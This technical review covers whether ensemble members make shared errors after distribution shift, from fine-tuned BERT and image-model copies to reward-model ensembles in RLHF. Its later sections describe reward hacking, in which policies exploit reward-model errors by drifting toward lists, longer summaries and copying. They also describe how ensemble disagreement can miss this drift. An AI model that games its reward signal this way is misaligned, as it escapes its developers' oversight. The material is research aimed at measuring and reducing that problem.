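The largest recent vision models learn from hundreds of millions of images or more, which changes what counts as a shift. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. The standard ImageNet corruptions may therefore be unfamiliar to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet but familiar to a model like CLIP. This suggests that members with different training data can back each other up, because inputs that have shifted for one may not have shifted for the other. It also means that a good result on the standard corruptions is weak evidence of how the ensemble will perform on inputs that are new to both members.

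LAION-C is their attempt to produce such inputs. It applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. Among nine models pretrained on the same web collection, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on these images, compared with about 10 on older shifted datasets. Models with very different accuracy must disagree often, but the weaker model may be right only where the stronger one is also right, and then it adds no protection. A wide spread in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models can correct one another. Because these nine shared their pretraining data, the comparison also can't measure what different data would add.

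Comparisons with people also give indirect evidence of whether different kinds of model make different mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measures how much models' mistakes on distorted images overlap with people's, beyond the overlap expected from accuracy alone. When the distortion removed fine detail, models trained on images and text matched human mistakes exceptionally well, while convolutional networks (the older family that includes ResNets) hardly matched them. Vision transformers had an advantage on a different group of distortions. If one model's mistakes resemble people's and another's do not, the two models can't be making all the same mistakes, but comparisons with people can't show how many they share.

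Web-scale models also differ in which foreign images they detect. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that CLIP was trained on about 400 million pairs of images and text, and DINOv2 on about 142 million selected images without labels. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results on one set of foreign images that closely resembled the familiar ones. A detector using DINOv2's features mistook 17% of the foreign images for familiar ones, compared with 30% for a detector using CLIP. DINOv2 still did poorly on some categories, which the paper links to possible gaps in its training data.

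These two models differ in both data and objective, so the comparison can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. Nor does a lower rate for one detector show that the other catches what it misses. It is therefore plausible that models trained on different web data still err differently after a shift, but the evidence is indirect. The direct measurements of shared errors are still those from 2021, which used ordinary ImageNet images. Even the most different pair of models in that work failed together more than twice as often as independent models would.

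## Many copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Experiments on ensembles of copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model seem to conflict. In some, copies that score nearly the same on ordinary data score very differently after the data shift. In others, the copies keep agreeing with one another while their accuracy falls.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether one sentence in a pair implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the added output layer and in the order of the training examples.

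On held-out MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed 93.1% of the time on average. Of 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies were right on 6,526 and wrong on 526. With an error rate of about 16% and a disagreement rate of 6.9%, the joint-failure bound implies that when one typical copy is wrong, another is also wrong at least 78% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which was designed so that shortcuts fail. A model can do well on MNLI partly by answering "implied" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. HANS includes pairs on which this rule fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS has only two possible answers, "implied" and "not implied", so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the copies' accuracy on pairs that reuse the same words but whose correct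 answer is "not implied".

| Kind of pair | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five kinds | 5% | 28% | 55% |

Small differences between fine-tuned copies can come from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that the test error of 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, and estimates that only 0.21 points would remain with unlimited test data. The spread on HANS is much too large for this explanation. Even with only 100 swapped pairs, chance would give copies of equal skill a standard deviation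 of about 4 points, but the actual standard deviation was 17.

Two copies must disagree on at least the percentage of pairs by which their accuracies differ, so the copies that scored 5% and 55% disagree on at least half of these pairs. Two copies picked at random differ by roughly 13 points on average, so their average disagreement rate is at least that high, about twice the rate on MNLI. But the average error rate more than quadruples, from 16% to 72%. Two copies with average accuracy are both wrong on at least 44% of these pairs, and even the best and worst copies are both wrong on at least 40%. The seed greatly affects a copy's accuracy, but adding a second copy is still poor protection against errors.

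The copies hardly differ on passive sentences. Nearly all of them predict that "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor". Since an average copy is right on only 1% of these pairs, two average copies can disagree on at most 2% of them. The same 100 models therefore vary widely on some sentences and hardly at all on others, though a person would find both kinds about equally easy. One possible reason is that the main words in each passive pair stay in the same order, so even a copy that has learned to use word order may be misled.

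### Defects that copies share and defects that they don't

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on in-distribution data but behave differently elsewhere. In that case, the seed determines which behaviour a copy learns. They contrast this with training data that reward a shortcut, where every copy should end up with the same defect. On this account, copies differ after a shift only where the training data did not determine how they would behave.

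In a repeat of the HANS experiment with a larger BERT, accuracy again varied widely with the fine-tuning seed and the pretraining seed, although every copy scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The differences were also systematic. Among 20 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are, the largest single pattern of differences accounted for 22% of the variation. It separated copies that treated "a man" and "a nurse" as contradictory from copies that didn't.

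In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of an image network to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. The test set for the fifth type had only 287 images, but the copies' accuracy varied more on it than its size would explain.

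They report disagreement directly for their main image experiment. It compares 50 ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The shifted images come from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The last two rows are based on the joint-failure bound.

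| | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | BiT copies, ImageNet | BiT copies, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 25.9% | 86.2% | 52.0% |
| Disagreement | 16.0% | 50.9% | 6.4% | 25.3% |
| Both wrong, at least | 16.1% | 48.7% | 10.6% | 35.4% |
| Minimum share of errors in common | 67% | 66% | 77% | 74% |

Disagreement among the BiT copies nearly quadrupled, while their error rate rose by a factor of 3.5. Disagreement can therefore keep up with error even when the copies share one pretrained model. The growth in disagreement looks smaller if one counts only the ImageNet classes that also appear in ObjectNet, because the copies already disagreed on 9.4% of ordinary images in those classes. D'Amour and colleagues don't give the accuracy on that subset, so the comparison with error is approximate. The two kinds of network also differ in size and training data, so one can't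 tell from the table how much of the BiT copies' greater overlap in errors comes from their shared pretraining.

### Copies that keep agreeing as accuracy falls

Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, asked which kind of randomness makes fine-tuned copies differ. They varied one source at a time: the random starting weights of the output layer, the order of the training examples, or the examples themselves, with each copy getting its own random tenth of the data. For images, they trained only a new output layer on top of a frozen CLIP model. For text, they fine-tuned all the weights of the GPT-2 and OPT language models.

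When the copies differed only in the output layer's starting weights, agreement between them fell along the same line as accuracy. When they differed only in the order or choice of examples, accuracy fell just as far, but agreement stayed much closer to its in-distribution level.

The table shows this indirectly, through the error in estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled data from how agreement changes. The error is a percentage of the true score, so if the true accuracy is 60% and the estimate is 82%, the error is 37%. The Amazon and Reddit columns are for models that learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and were then tested on questions about product reviews and forum posts. SNLI is another collection of sentence pairs, used to test models trained on MNLI.

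| What varies between copies | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Amazon | Reddit | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the output layer | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Order of the examples | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Choice of examples | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

Different training examples help surprisingly little. Jiang and colleagues had found that among networks trained from scratch, different training data produced more disagreement than different starting weights did. When Saxena and colleagues trained a small ResNet from scratch for up to 200 epochs (passes through the data), all three sources of randomness produced matching lines. The problem therefore seems to come from light fine-tuning, not from the sources of randomness.

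They offer no theory of why the output layer matters so much, but one explanation is plausible for the frozen CLIP model. If only a linear output layer is trainable, the loss surface is a single bowl, so different runs can't settle in separate low regions. Copies that start from the same weights and see the same examples in a different order move towards the same solution. Copies that start from different random weights keep some of their initial differences, because training changes the weights very slowly in directions along which the training images hardly vary. Shifted images may vary more in those directions, and then the remaining differences can change the copies' answers.

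In an invented example, someone relies on a second copy of a model. Each copy errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and 40% of shifted ones. The copies disagree on 5% of ordinary inputs and, if agreement is unchanged, on 5% of shifted ones too.

| | Before the shift | After, if disagreement stays the same | After, if disagreement grows with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy wrong | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Disagreement | 5% | 5% | 40% |
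| Both wrong, at least | 2.5% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Minimum share of errors in common | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | at most 2.6% | 37–39% | at most 33% |

If disagreement stays at 5%, the second copy can catch at most one in 16 of the first copy's errors. The two copies still agree on 95% of inputs, so an operator who monitors only their agreement would see no sign that anything had changed. Real copies probably catch somewhat more errors, since Saxena and colleagues describe agreement as only close to unchanged.

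The rule that only a random output layer works is also less firm than the table suggests. In further tests, the three sources of randomness often gave similar results:

| Test | Output layer | Order | Choice of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with all weights fine-tuned, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 29.4% | 70.0% | 33.6% |
| BERT, Reddit questions | 8.6% | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| Frozen GPT-2, SNLI | 5.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
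| GPT-2 writing its own answers, Reddit questions | 6.6% | 6.6% | 10.1% |

The models in the last row have no added output layer, so the first column refers to varying the starting values of a small set of added parameters instead. The evidence for the rule is strongest for image classifiers built on frozen features and rather mixed for language models.

Saxena and colleagues also combined language models from different families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, after fine-tuning them on the same task. Agreement again fell in line with accuracy. The estimates were off by only 3.6% on the Amazon and Reddit questions and by 2.9% on SNLI. But this only shows that disagreement grew about as fast as error, so the models could still have shared many of their mistakes.

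### What could reconcile the results

The results conflict less than they appear to. McCoy and colleagues measured how much accuracy varies between copies, whereas Saxena and colleagues measured whether agreement falls as fast as accuracy. Accuracy on HANS varies very widely between copies, but the figures are compatible with disagreement that grows much more slowly than error.

The experiments also used different sources of randomness. Each of the 100 BERT copies had its own random output layer and its own order of examples, so their variety doesn't contradict the finding that order alone is often too little to produce it. Because the two always varied together, we can't tell whether the output layer was responsible. In the BiT experiment, ten of the 30 copies started with an output layer of zeros, so they differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning itself. Their disagreement rate could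 have helped to separate the two effects, but D'Amour and colleagues report only one rate for all 30.

Another difference is how far fine-tuning moved the weights. The BERT copies were trained for three epochs with BERT's published code, for which its developers recommend learning rates of 2 to 5 × 10⁻⁵. For question answering, Saxena and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs, but when they varied the output layer or the order of the examples, they used learning rates about a hundred times lower, 2 to 4 × 10⁻⁷. When they varied the choice of examples, they used rates up to 40 × 10⁻⁷. Their copies may have stayed too close to the pretrained model to develop their own behaviour. Saxena and colleagues note that the source of randomness matters less as the pretrained weights move further. Changing the learning rate made no difference in their tests with CLIP, but those tests trained only the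 output layer, so even a high rate couldn't have changed the features that all the copies shared.

The kind of shift probably matters most. Image corruptions make every feature less reliable for all the copies, whereas HANS separates two rules that give nearly the same answers on MNLI. If some copies learn one rule and some the other, the difference shows up only on a test where the rules conflict.

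Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found direct evidence of two groups among the same 100 BERT copies. They took two copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and tested the models on the straight line between them,

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If the loss stays low all along the line, the two copies lie in the same low region, or basin, of the loss landscape. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. Copies that did well on the word-reuse pairs in HANS were connected to one another, and so were copies that did badly, but barriers tended to separate the two groups. The larger group had learned to use sentence structure. The smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Juneja and colleagues found the barriers using only ordinary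 MNLI data, so the difference between the groups was detectable without HANS. (The groups' accuracy on MNLI also differed slightly.)

Longer training might not bring the groups together. As copies continued training to recognise duplicate questions, some near the boundary between two groups drifted towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group became more settled in it.

Copies that did well on another type of HANS pair tended to come from the smaller group. In these pairs, a sentence such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" is followed by "The senators ran", which it doesn't imply. A copy from each group might therefore catch some of the other's mistakes, though the best of all 100 copies was right on only 24% of these pairs. Two or three fine-tuned copies may also all come from the same group, and in a large ensemble a majority vote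 would usually follow the larger group.

### Copies that stay in one region

Image classifiers seem less likely to split into groups like this. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks and found no significant drop in accuracy on the straight line between the weights of copies from the same pretrained network. They call the region these copies share the "pre-train basin".

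To measure how much shared pretraining hurts an ensemble, they compared five copies of one pretrained network with five networks each pretrained separately on ImageNet. The last column gives the fraction of the ensemble's errors that separate pretraining removes.

| Pretraining | Task | Five copies of one network | Five separately pretrained networks | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.69% | 7% |
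| With labels | CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.82% | 8% |
| With labels | SUN-397 (scenes) | 62.23% | 64.65% | 6% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.14% | 8% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 88.10% | 6% |
| Without labels | SUN-397 (scenes) | 65.77% | 67.04% | 4% |

Separate pretraining helps every time, but not by much. The table covers only ordinary test images, so it doesn't show whether the benefit grows after a shift.

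Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tried to get more varied copies from a single pretrained network by raising the learning rate again after fine-tuning and collecting further copies. With a low rate, the new copies were so similar that combining them hardly helped. With a high rate and long training, they left the basin but lost much of the benefit of pretraining, and adding more of them eventually made the ensemble worse. A moderate rate worked best. The most successful version started every new copy from the same fine-tuned network. It beat ordinary fine-tuned copies in five of the six comparisons, and for scenes with labelled pretraining it closed about 80% of the gap between those copies and separately pretrained networks.

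That improvement didn't carry over to corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where the moderate-rate ensembles did worse than ordinary fine-tuned copies. Ensembles collected with a low learning rate had almost the same accuracy with one member as with five, so the extra members barely helped when errors were most common. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that diversity matters even more after a shift.

They also found that staying in one region has an advantage, because the members' weights can then be averaged to make a single model. On the corrupted images, the model averaged from the moderate-rate copies was more accurate than the ensemble of the same copies, and considerably more accurate than an ensemble of ordinary fine-tuned copies. But a single model can't disagree with itself, so this gain in robustness means losing any warning from disagreement.

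### Sharing everything but the last layer

The members of a last-layer ensemble share one network except for the output layer, or head, which is separate for each member. Running the ensemble takes little more computation than running one model. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this design as the extreme case of networks that branch into separate members at some depth.

Starting the heads from different random weights may not keep their predictions different for long. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) points out that all the heads receive the same frozen features, labels and objective, so training can lead them to similar predictions even if their weights differ. In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) found that the predictions of ensembles of 100 heads varied widely early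 in training, but in some experiments the variance later fell almost to zero.

Longer training therefore gives the copies time to move away from the pretrained model and from one another when all the weights are trainable, but it removes their initial differences when only the heads are trainable. This may limit how widely the CLIP result applies, since a random output layer can produce disagreement only while some trace of its starting weights remains.

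Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, trained 32 randomly initialized heads for 40 epochs on the frozen features of a small image network. The average cosine similarity between the heads' weights was about 0.96 after training, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. A penalty that pushed the weights apart reduced this to about 0.02, but the heads' predictions remained nearly identical. A penalty on the heads' internal activations worked better because it acts on what the heads compute and not just on their weights.

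The next table compares ten-member ensembles trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. The variance is measured on images from those classes. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting images from the other five classes and images of house numbers, using mutual information for the ensembles and confidence for the single network.

| | Variance of predictions (× 1,000) | Calibration error (points) | AUROC, other classes | AUROC, house numbers |
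|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 11.9 | 62.3% | 72.3% |
| Heads with weights pushed apart | 0.05 | 13.5 | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Heads with activations pushed apart | 9.3 | 9.0 | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 3.5 | 66.6% | 67.2% |

The penalty on activations recovers about 40% of the deep ensemble's variance, but the added disagreement makes detection worse. The heads can use only the features they share, and if those features don't separate foreign images from familiar ones, forcing the heads to differ may just make them disagree more on both.

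Adding more heads doesn't solve the problem either. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that heads with identical settings converged, and that five heads with varied settings gave a better uncertainty signal than fifteen identical ones.

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues found that variety among the heads did improve detection when the frozen network was stronger. Compared with random starts alone, adding the penalty on activations raised the AUROC of 32 heads from 81.2% to 85.8% for images that resembled the familiar ones, and from 85.8% to 91.2% for very different images. But the ordinary confidence of a single classifier on the same network did about as well, at 85.9% and 90.9%.

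## Reward models with shared and separate pretraining

Researchers chose the shifted data in the experiments on fine-tuned copies, but with a reward model the shift comes from ordinary use. A reward model is a network, usually a fine-tuned language model, that scores an answer to a prompt by predicting how much people would like it. Developers train another language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. As the policy changes, so do the answers that the reward model has to score.

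### How optimization shifts the inputs

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a person preferred. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same constant to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Two reward models can give very different scores and still rank all the answers identically, which makes the variance of raw scores a poor measure of disagreement.

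Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the policy's weights to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

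Every reward model overrates some bad answers, and both methods favor those answers, a problem known as reward hacking. RLHF is the harsher test because choosing the best of 64 answers moves the distribution by at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence, while RLHF with a small $\lambda$ can move it much further. An ensemble should help if its members overrate different answers, since the other members' scores can then reveal one member's mistake.

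### The conjecture that shared pretraining is to blame

Gleave and Irving (2022) had poor results with an early ensemble of reward models, described in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They started every member from the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters in the main experiments. They gave each member a new random output layer and fine-tuned all its weights on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For each member, they used a random half of the comparisons and gave them double weight.

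They first used disagreement to choose which comparisons to pay people to label. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one on which the members' predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

That failure could have had other causes. For example, the comparisons might all have been about equally informative. So Gleave and Irving trained a separate reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and measured how far the ensemble's predictions were from them. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and this error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, and a correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation. The averaged predictions were reasonably well calibrated, so the weakness was specific to disagreement.

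Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to that model, but this may also leave the members too similar. They recommended pretraining several models but did not test this. Their results came from a single task. The correlation was also still rising slowly as they added members, so small ensembles may have been part of the problem.

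### Five pretraining runs, 25 reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models that share a pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed with reward models from separate pretraining runs. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

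All the pretraining runs used the same architecture and collection of web text, C4. The pretraining seed set a model's starting weights and, because no run got through all of C4, which part of it the model trained on. The experiment therefore measures what repeating pretraining with a different seed adds, but it can't show what a different corpus or architecture would add.

The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. On held-out data from each task, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy in percent.

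| Size | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal answers. When two of the largest models each chose between the same two Reddit summaries from the starting policy, they disagreed 14% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 22% if they didn't. Suppose they erred on these pairs as often as on the held-out ones, about 28.6% of the time. With only two possible choices the joint-failure bound is exact, so a second model would repeat about 75% of the first one's errors after shared pretraining and 62% after separate pretraining. (Some of these errors are probably comparisons on which people themselves disagree, and no change of seed can remove those.)

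### Disagreement under selection and under training

Eisenstein and colleagues next let one reward model choose the best of $n$ answers and had the others score its choice. These are the average scores for the largest models on Reddit summaries:

| Summaries to choose from | Model that chose | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
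| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Reward models from the same pretraining run as the model that chose the summary overrate it almost as much as that model does, so they are weaker checks on the choice than models from other runs. But the table gives little sign that disagreement grows with $n$, the number of summaries to choose from. The improvement in score measured by models from other runs is 76% of that measured by the choosing model, whether $n$ is 2 or 64. For models from the same run, the figures are 90% at $n = 2$ and 89% at $n = 64$. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these percentages would be the correlations between the models' scores. Selection seems mostly to exploit existing differences between the models.

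Given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers 55–61% of the time, depending on task and model size. Two models from the same run did so 31–45% of the time. Two random picks would differ 94% of the time.

On this measure, separate pretraining mattered less for larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the gap between same-run and separate-run pairs shrank from 25 to 17 percentage points for summaries and from 21 to 11 for dialogue, mainly because models from the same run disagreed more. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate to today's far larger models, but the trend gives some reason to doubt that shared pretraining is always as harmful as it was here.

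RLHF provides better evidence of growing disagreement. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five new Reddit summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, and fell most when $\lambda$ was low and the policy could move furthest. The correlation was substantially lower between models from different pretraining runs than between models that shared one. The paper shows these correlations only in a plot. Part of the fall might come from the policy's summaries becoming more alike, since similar summaries are harder to rank consistently.

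### What the ensembles gain

Each ensemble had five members, which differed in either their pretraining seeds or their fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The choice made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

Ensembles of the largest models improved best-of-$n$ selection modestly. A larger T5 reward model compared the chosen answers with answers from the starting policy. For the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen answer won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. For the best of 32 dialogue answers, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

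The difference was larger in RLHF, where a weaker penalty makes it easier for the policy to exploit errors. The next table shows the larger model's average score for policies trained on Reddit summaries. The ensembles used the median of their members' scores.

| Reward model used in training | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.03$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
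| 220 million, five fine-tuning seeds | −0.38 | −0.51 | −1.94 |
| 220 million, five pretraining seeds | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.87 |
| 770 million, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million, five fine-tuning seeds | 0.81 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| 770 million, five pretraining seeds | 0.85 | 1.90 | 2.01 |

At 770 million parameters, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 made the policy worse under a single reward model or an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, but still improved it under an ensemble of pretraining seeds. At 220 million parameters, all three policies got worse. At 3 billion, all three kept improving, but their ranking stayed the same (1.73, 2.21 and 2.43 at the weakest penalty).

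The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare the answers. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings revealed more reward hacking in RLHF than the T5 model's did. Its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for best-of-32 dialogue answers. Neither kind helped much for factual consistency.

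These results partly support Gleave and Irving's conjecture. Separately pretrained reward models differ more, and the extra differences are useful. But varying only the fine-tuning seed also gave some benefit, and a good deal of reward hacking remained even with separate pretraining.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for habits that policies picked up during RLHF with the 770-million-parameter models. They compared policies trained against the ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds to policies trained against its individual members.

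On dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. After training, lists made up roughly 50% of answers for the ensemble and for three of its members. Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post, a measure of copying. Training for factual consistency instead made news summaries shorter and removed their numbers, presumably because summaries with fewer claims contain fewer errors.

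Some of these habits come from the preference data. In the data for Reddit summaries, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer and copied slightly more. Every member learned from those data, so changing the pretraining seed can't remove these habits. Lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The members may have picked up that tendency from something subtler in the preference data, or from the corpus and architecture they shared.

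The members' rankings can diverge during training even while they all reward the same bad habits, because the rank correlation compares summaries that the policy writes at one moment. Five reward models can all score long summaries above short ones, which pushes the policy towards length, and still rank five long summaries in different orders. An operator who watched those rankings would see disagreement grow but could not tell from it that the summaries had become too long.

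Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that RLHF can push answers far from that boundary, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This diversity collapse occurs here even though the members were pretrained separately.

### Ensembles that share most of their weights

Pretraining five large language models is rarely affordable, so most later work has sought useful disagreement among members that share one pretrained model. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights $W$ and learns a small correction, $W + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. Each member gets its own $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the corrections initially have no effect, even though $A$ is random.

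Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that five such members were too alike. Their disagreement rose quickly early in RLHF, but after that it barely distinguished good answers from those of an over-optimized policy. Adding a loss term that pushed the members' $A$ matrices apart made disagreement rise more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

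Zhai and colleagues trained a policy on the average score of these more varied members, but it still ended up with answers that a larger reward model, standing in for human judgement, scored as worse. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the reward stopped this, so their disagreement carried useful information that averaging alone did not use. However, the penalty also discourages good answers that are unfamiliar.

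Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing can also make each of them worse. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that such a reward, applied to language models with partly shared training, increased their spread 2.3 to 2.7 times, but higher loss in the individual members offset 93–106% of the added spread.

Last-layer ensembles are cheaper still. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, which they have since revised, trained ten output heads on one frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance between the heads' scores for a good answer was 3.8 to 5.1, depending on the type of prompt. That looks like strong disagreement, but much of it disappears when one compares answers:

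| Type of prompt | Mean variance of the good answer's score | Mean variance of the gap between good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On reasoning prompts, the heads' scores differ almost entirely by a constant, which doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Eisenstein and colleagues guarded against this with a small training penalty that kept each pair's scores centred on zero. The heads also trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of their differences may be left over from their random starting weights.

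Even so, the remaining disagreement can be useful. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, with scores from an ensemble of ten Gemma-based reward models. Ordinary training left the policy no better than its starting point in 29% of 80 runs. When the penalty for moving away from the starting point grew with the variance of the scores, this fell to 5%. The benefit was fewer bad outcomes, since the average quality of the policies hardly changed. If most variances were above one, the new penalty was also stronger overall, and some of the benefit may have come from changing the policy less.

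The revised 2024 paper avoids much of that problem by comparing policies within the same limits on KL divergence. Its ensemble had 20 heads on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Each run took its reward from one head and estimated the uncertainty from the other 19. With ordinary training, the risk that a seven-billion-parameter policy ended up no better than it began rose from 28% to 64% as the limit rose from 0.5 to 8. Subtracting a baseline from the reward and dividing the result by the variance kept the risk at 5–7%. With a smaller policy, this method made almost no difference at the tightest limits and reduced the risk from 38% to 25% at the loosest.

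Subtracting a multiple of the variance barely helped in the same tests (27–62%). This seems to contradict Zhai and colleagues, but they subtracted the standard deviation from the average of five more varied members, whereas Banerjee and colleagues corrected the score of a single head and used a small, fixed multiplier. Banerjee and colleagues also didn't test the average of all 20 heads, so it is unclear how much of the improvement plain averaging would have brought. If all the heads overrate an answer by the same amount, its variance is low, so dividing by the variance gives that shared error extra weight.

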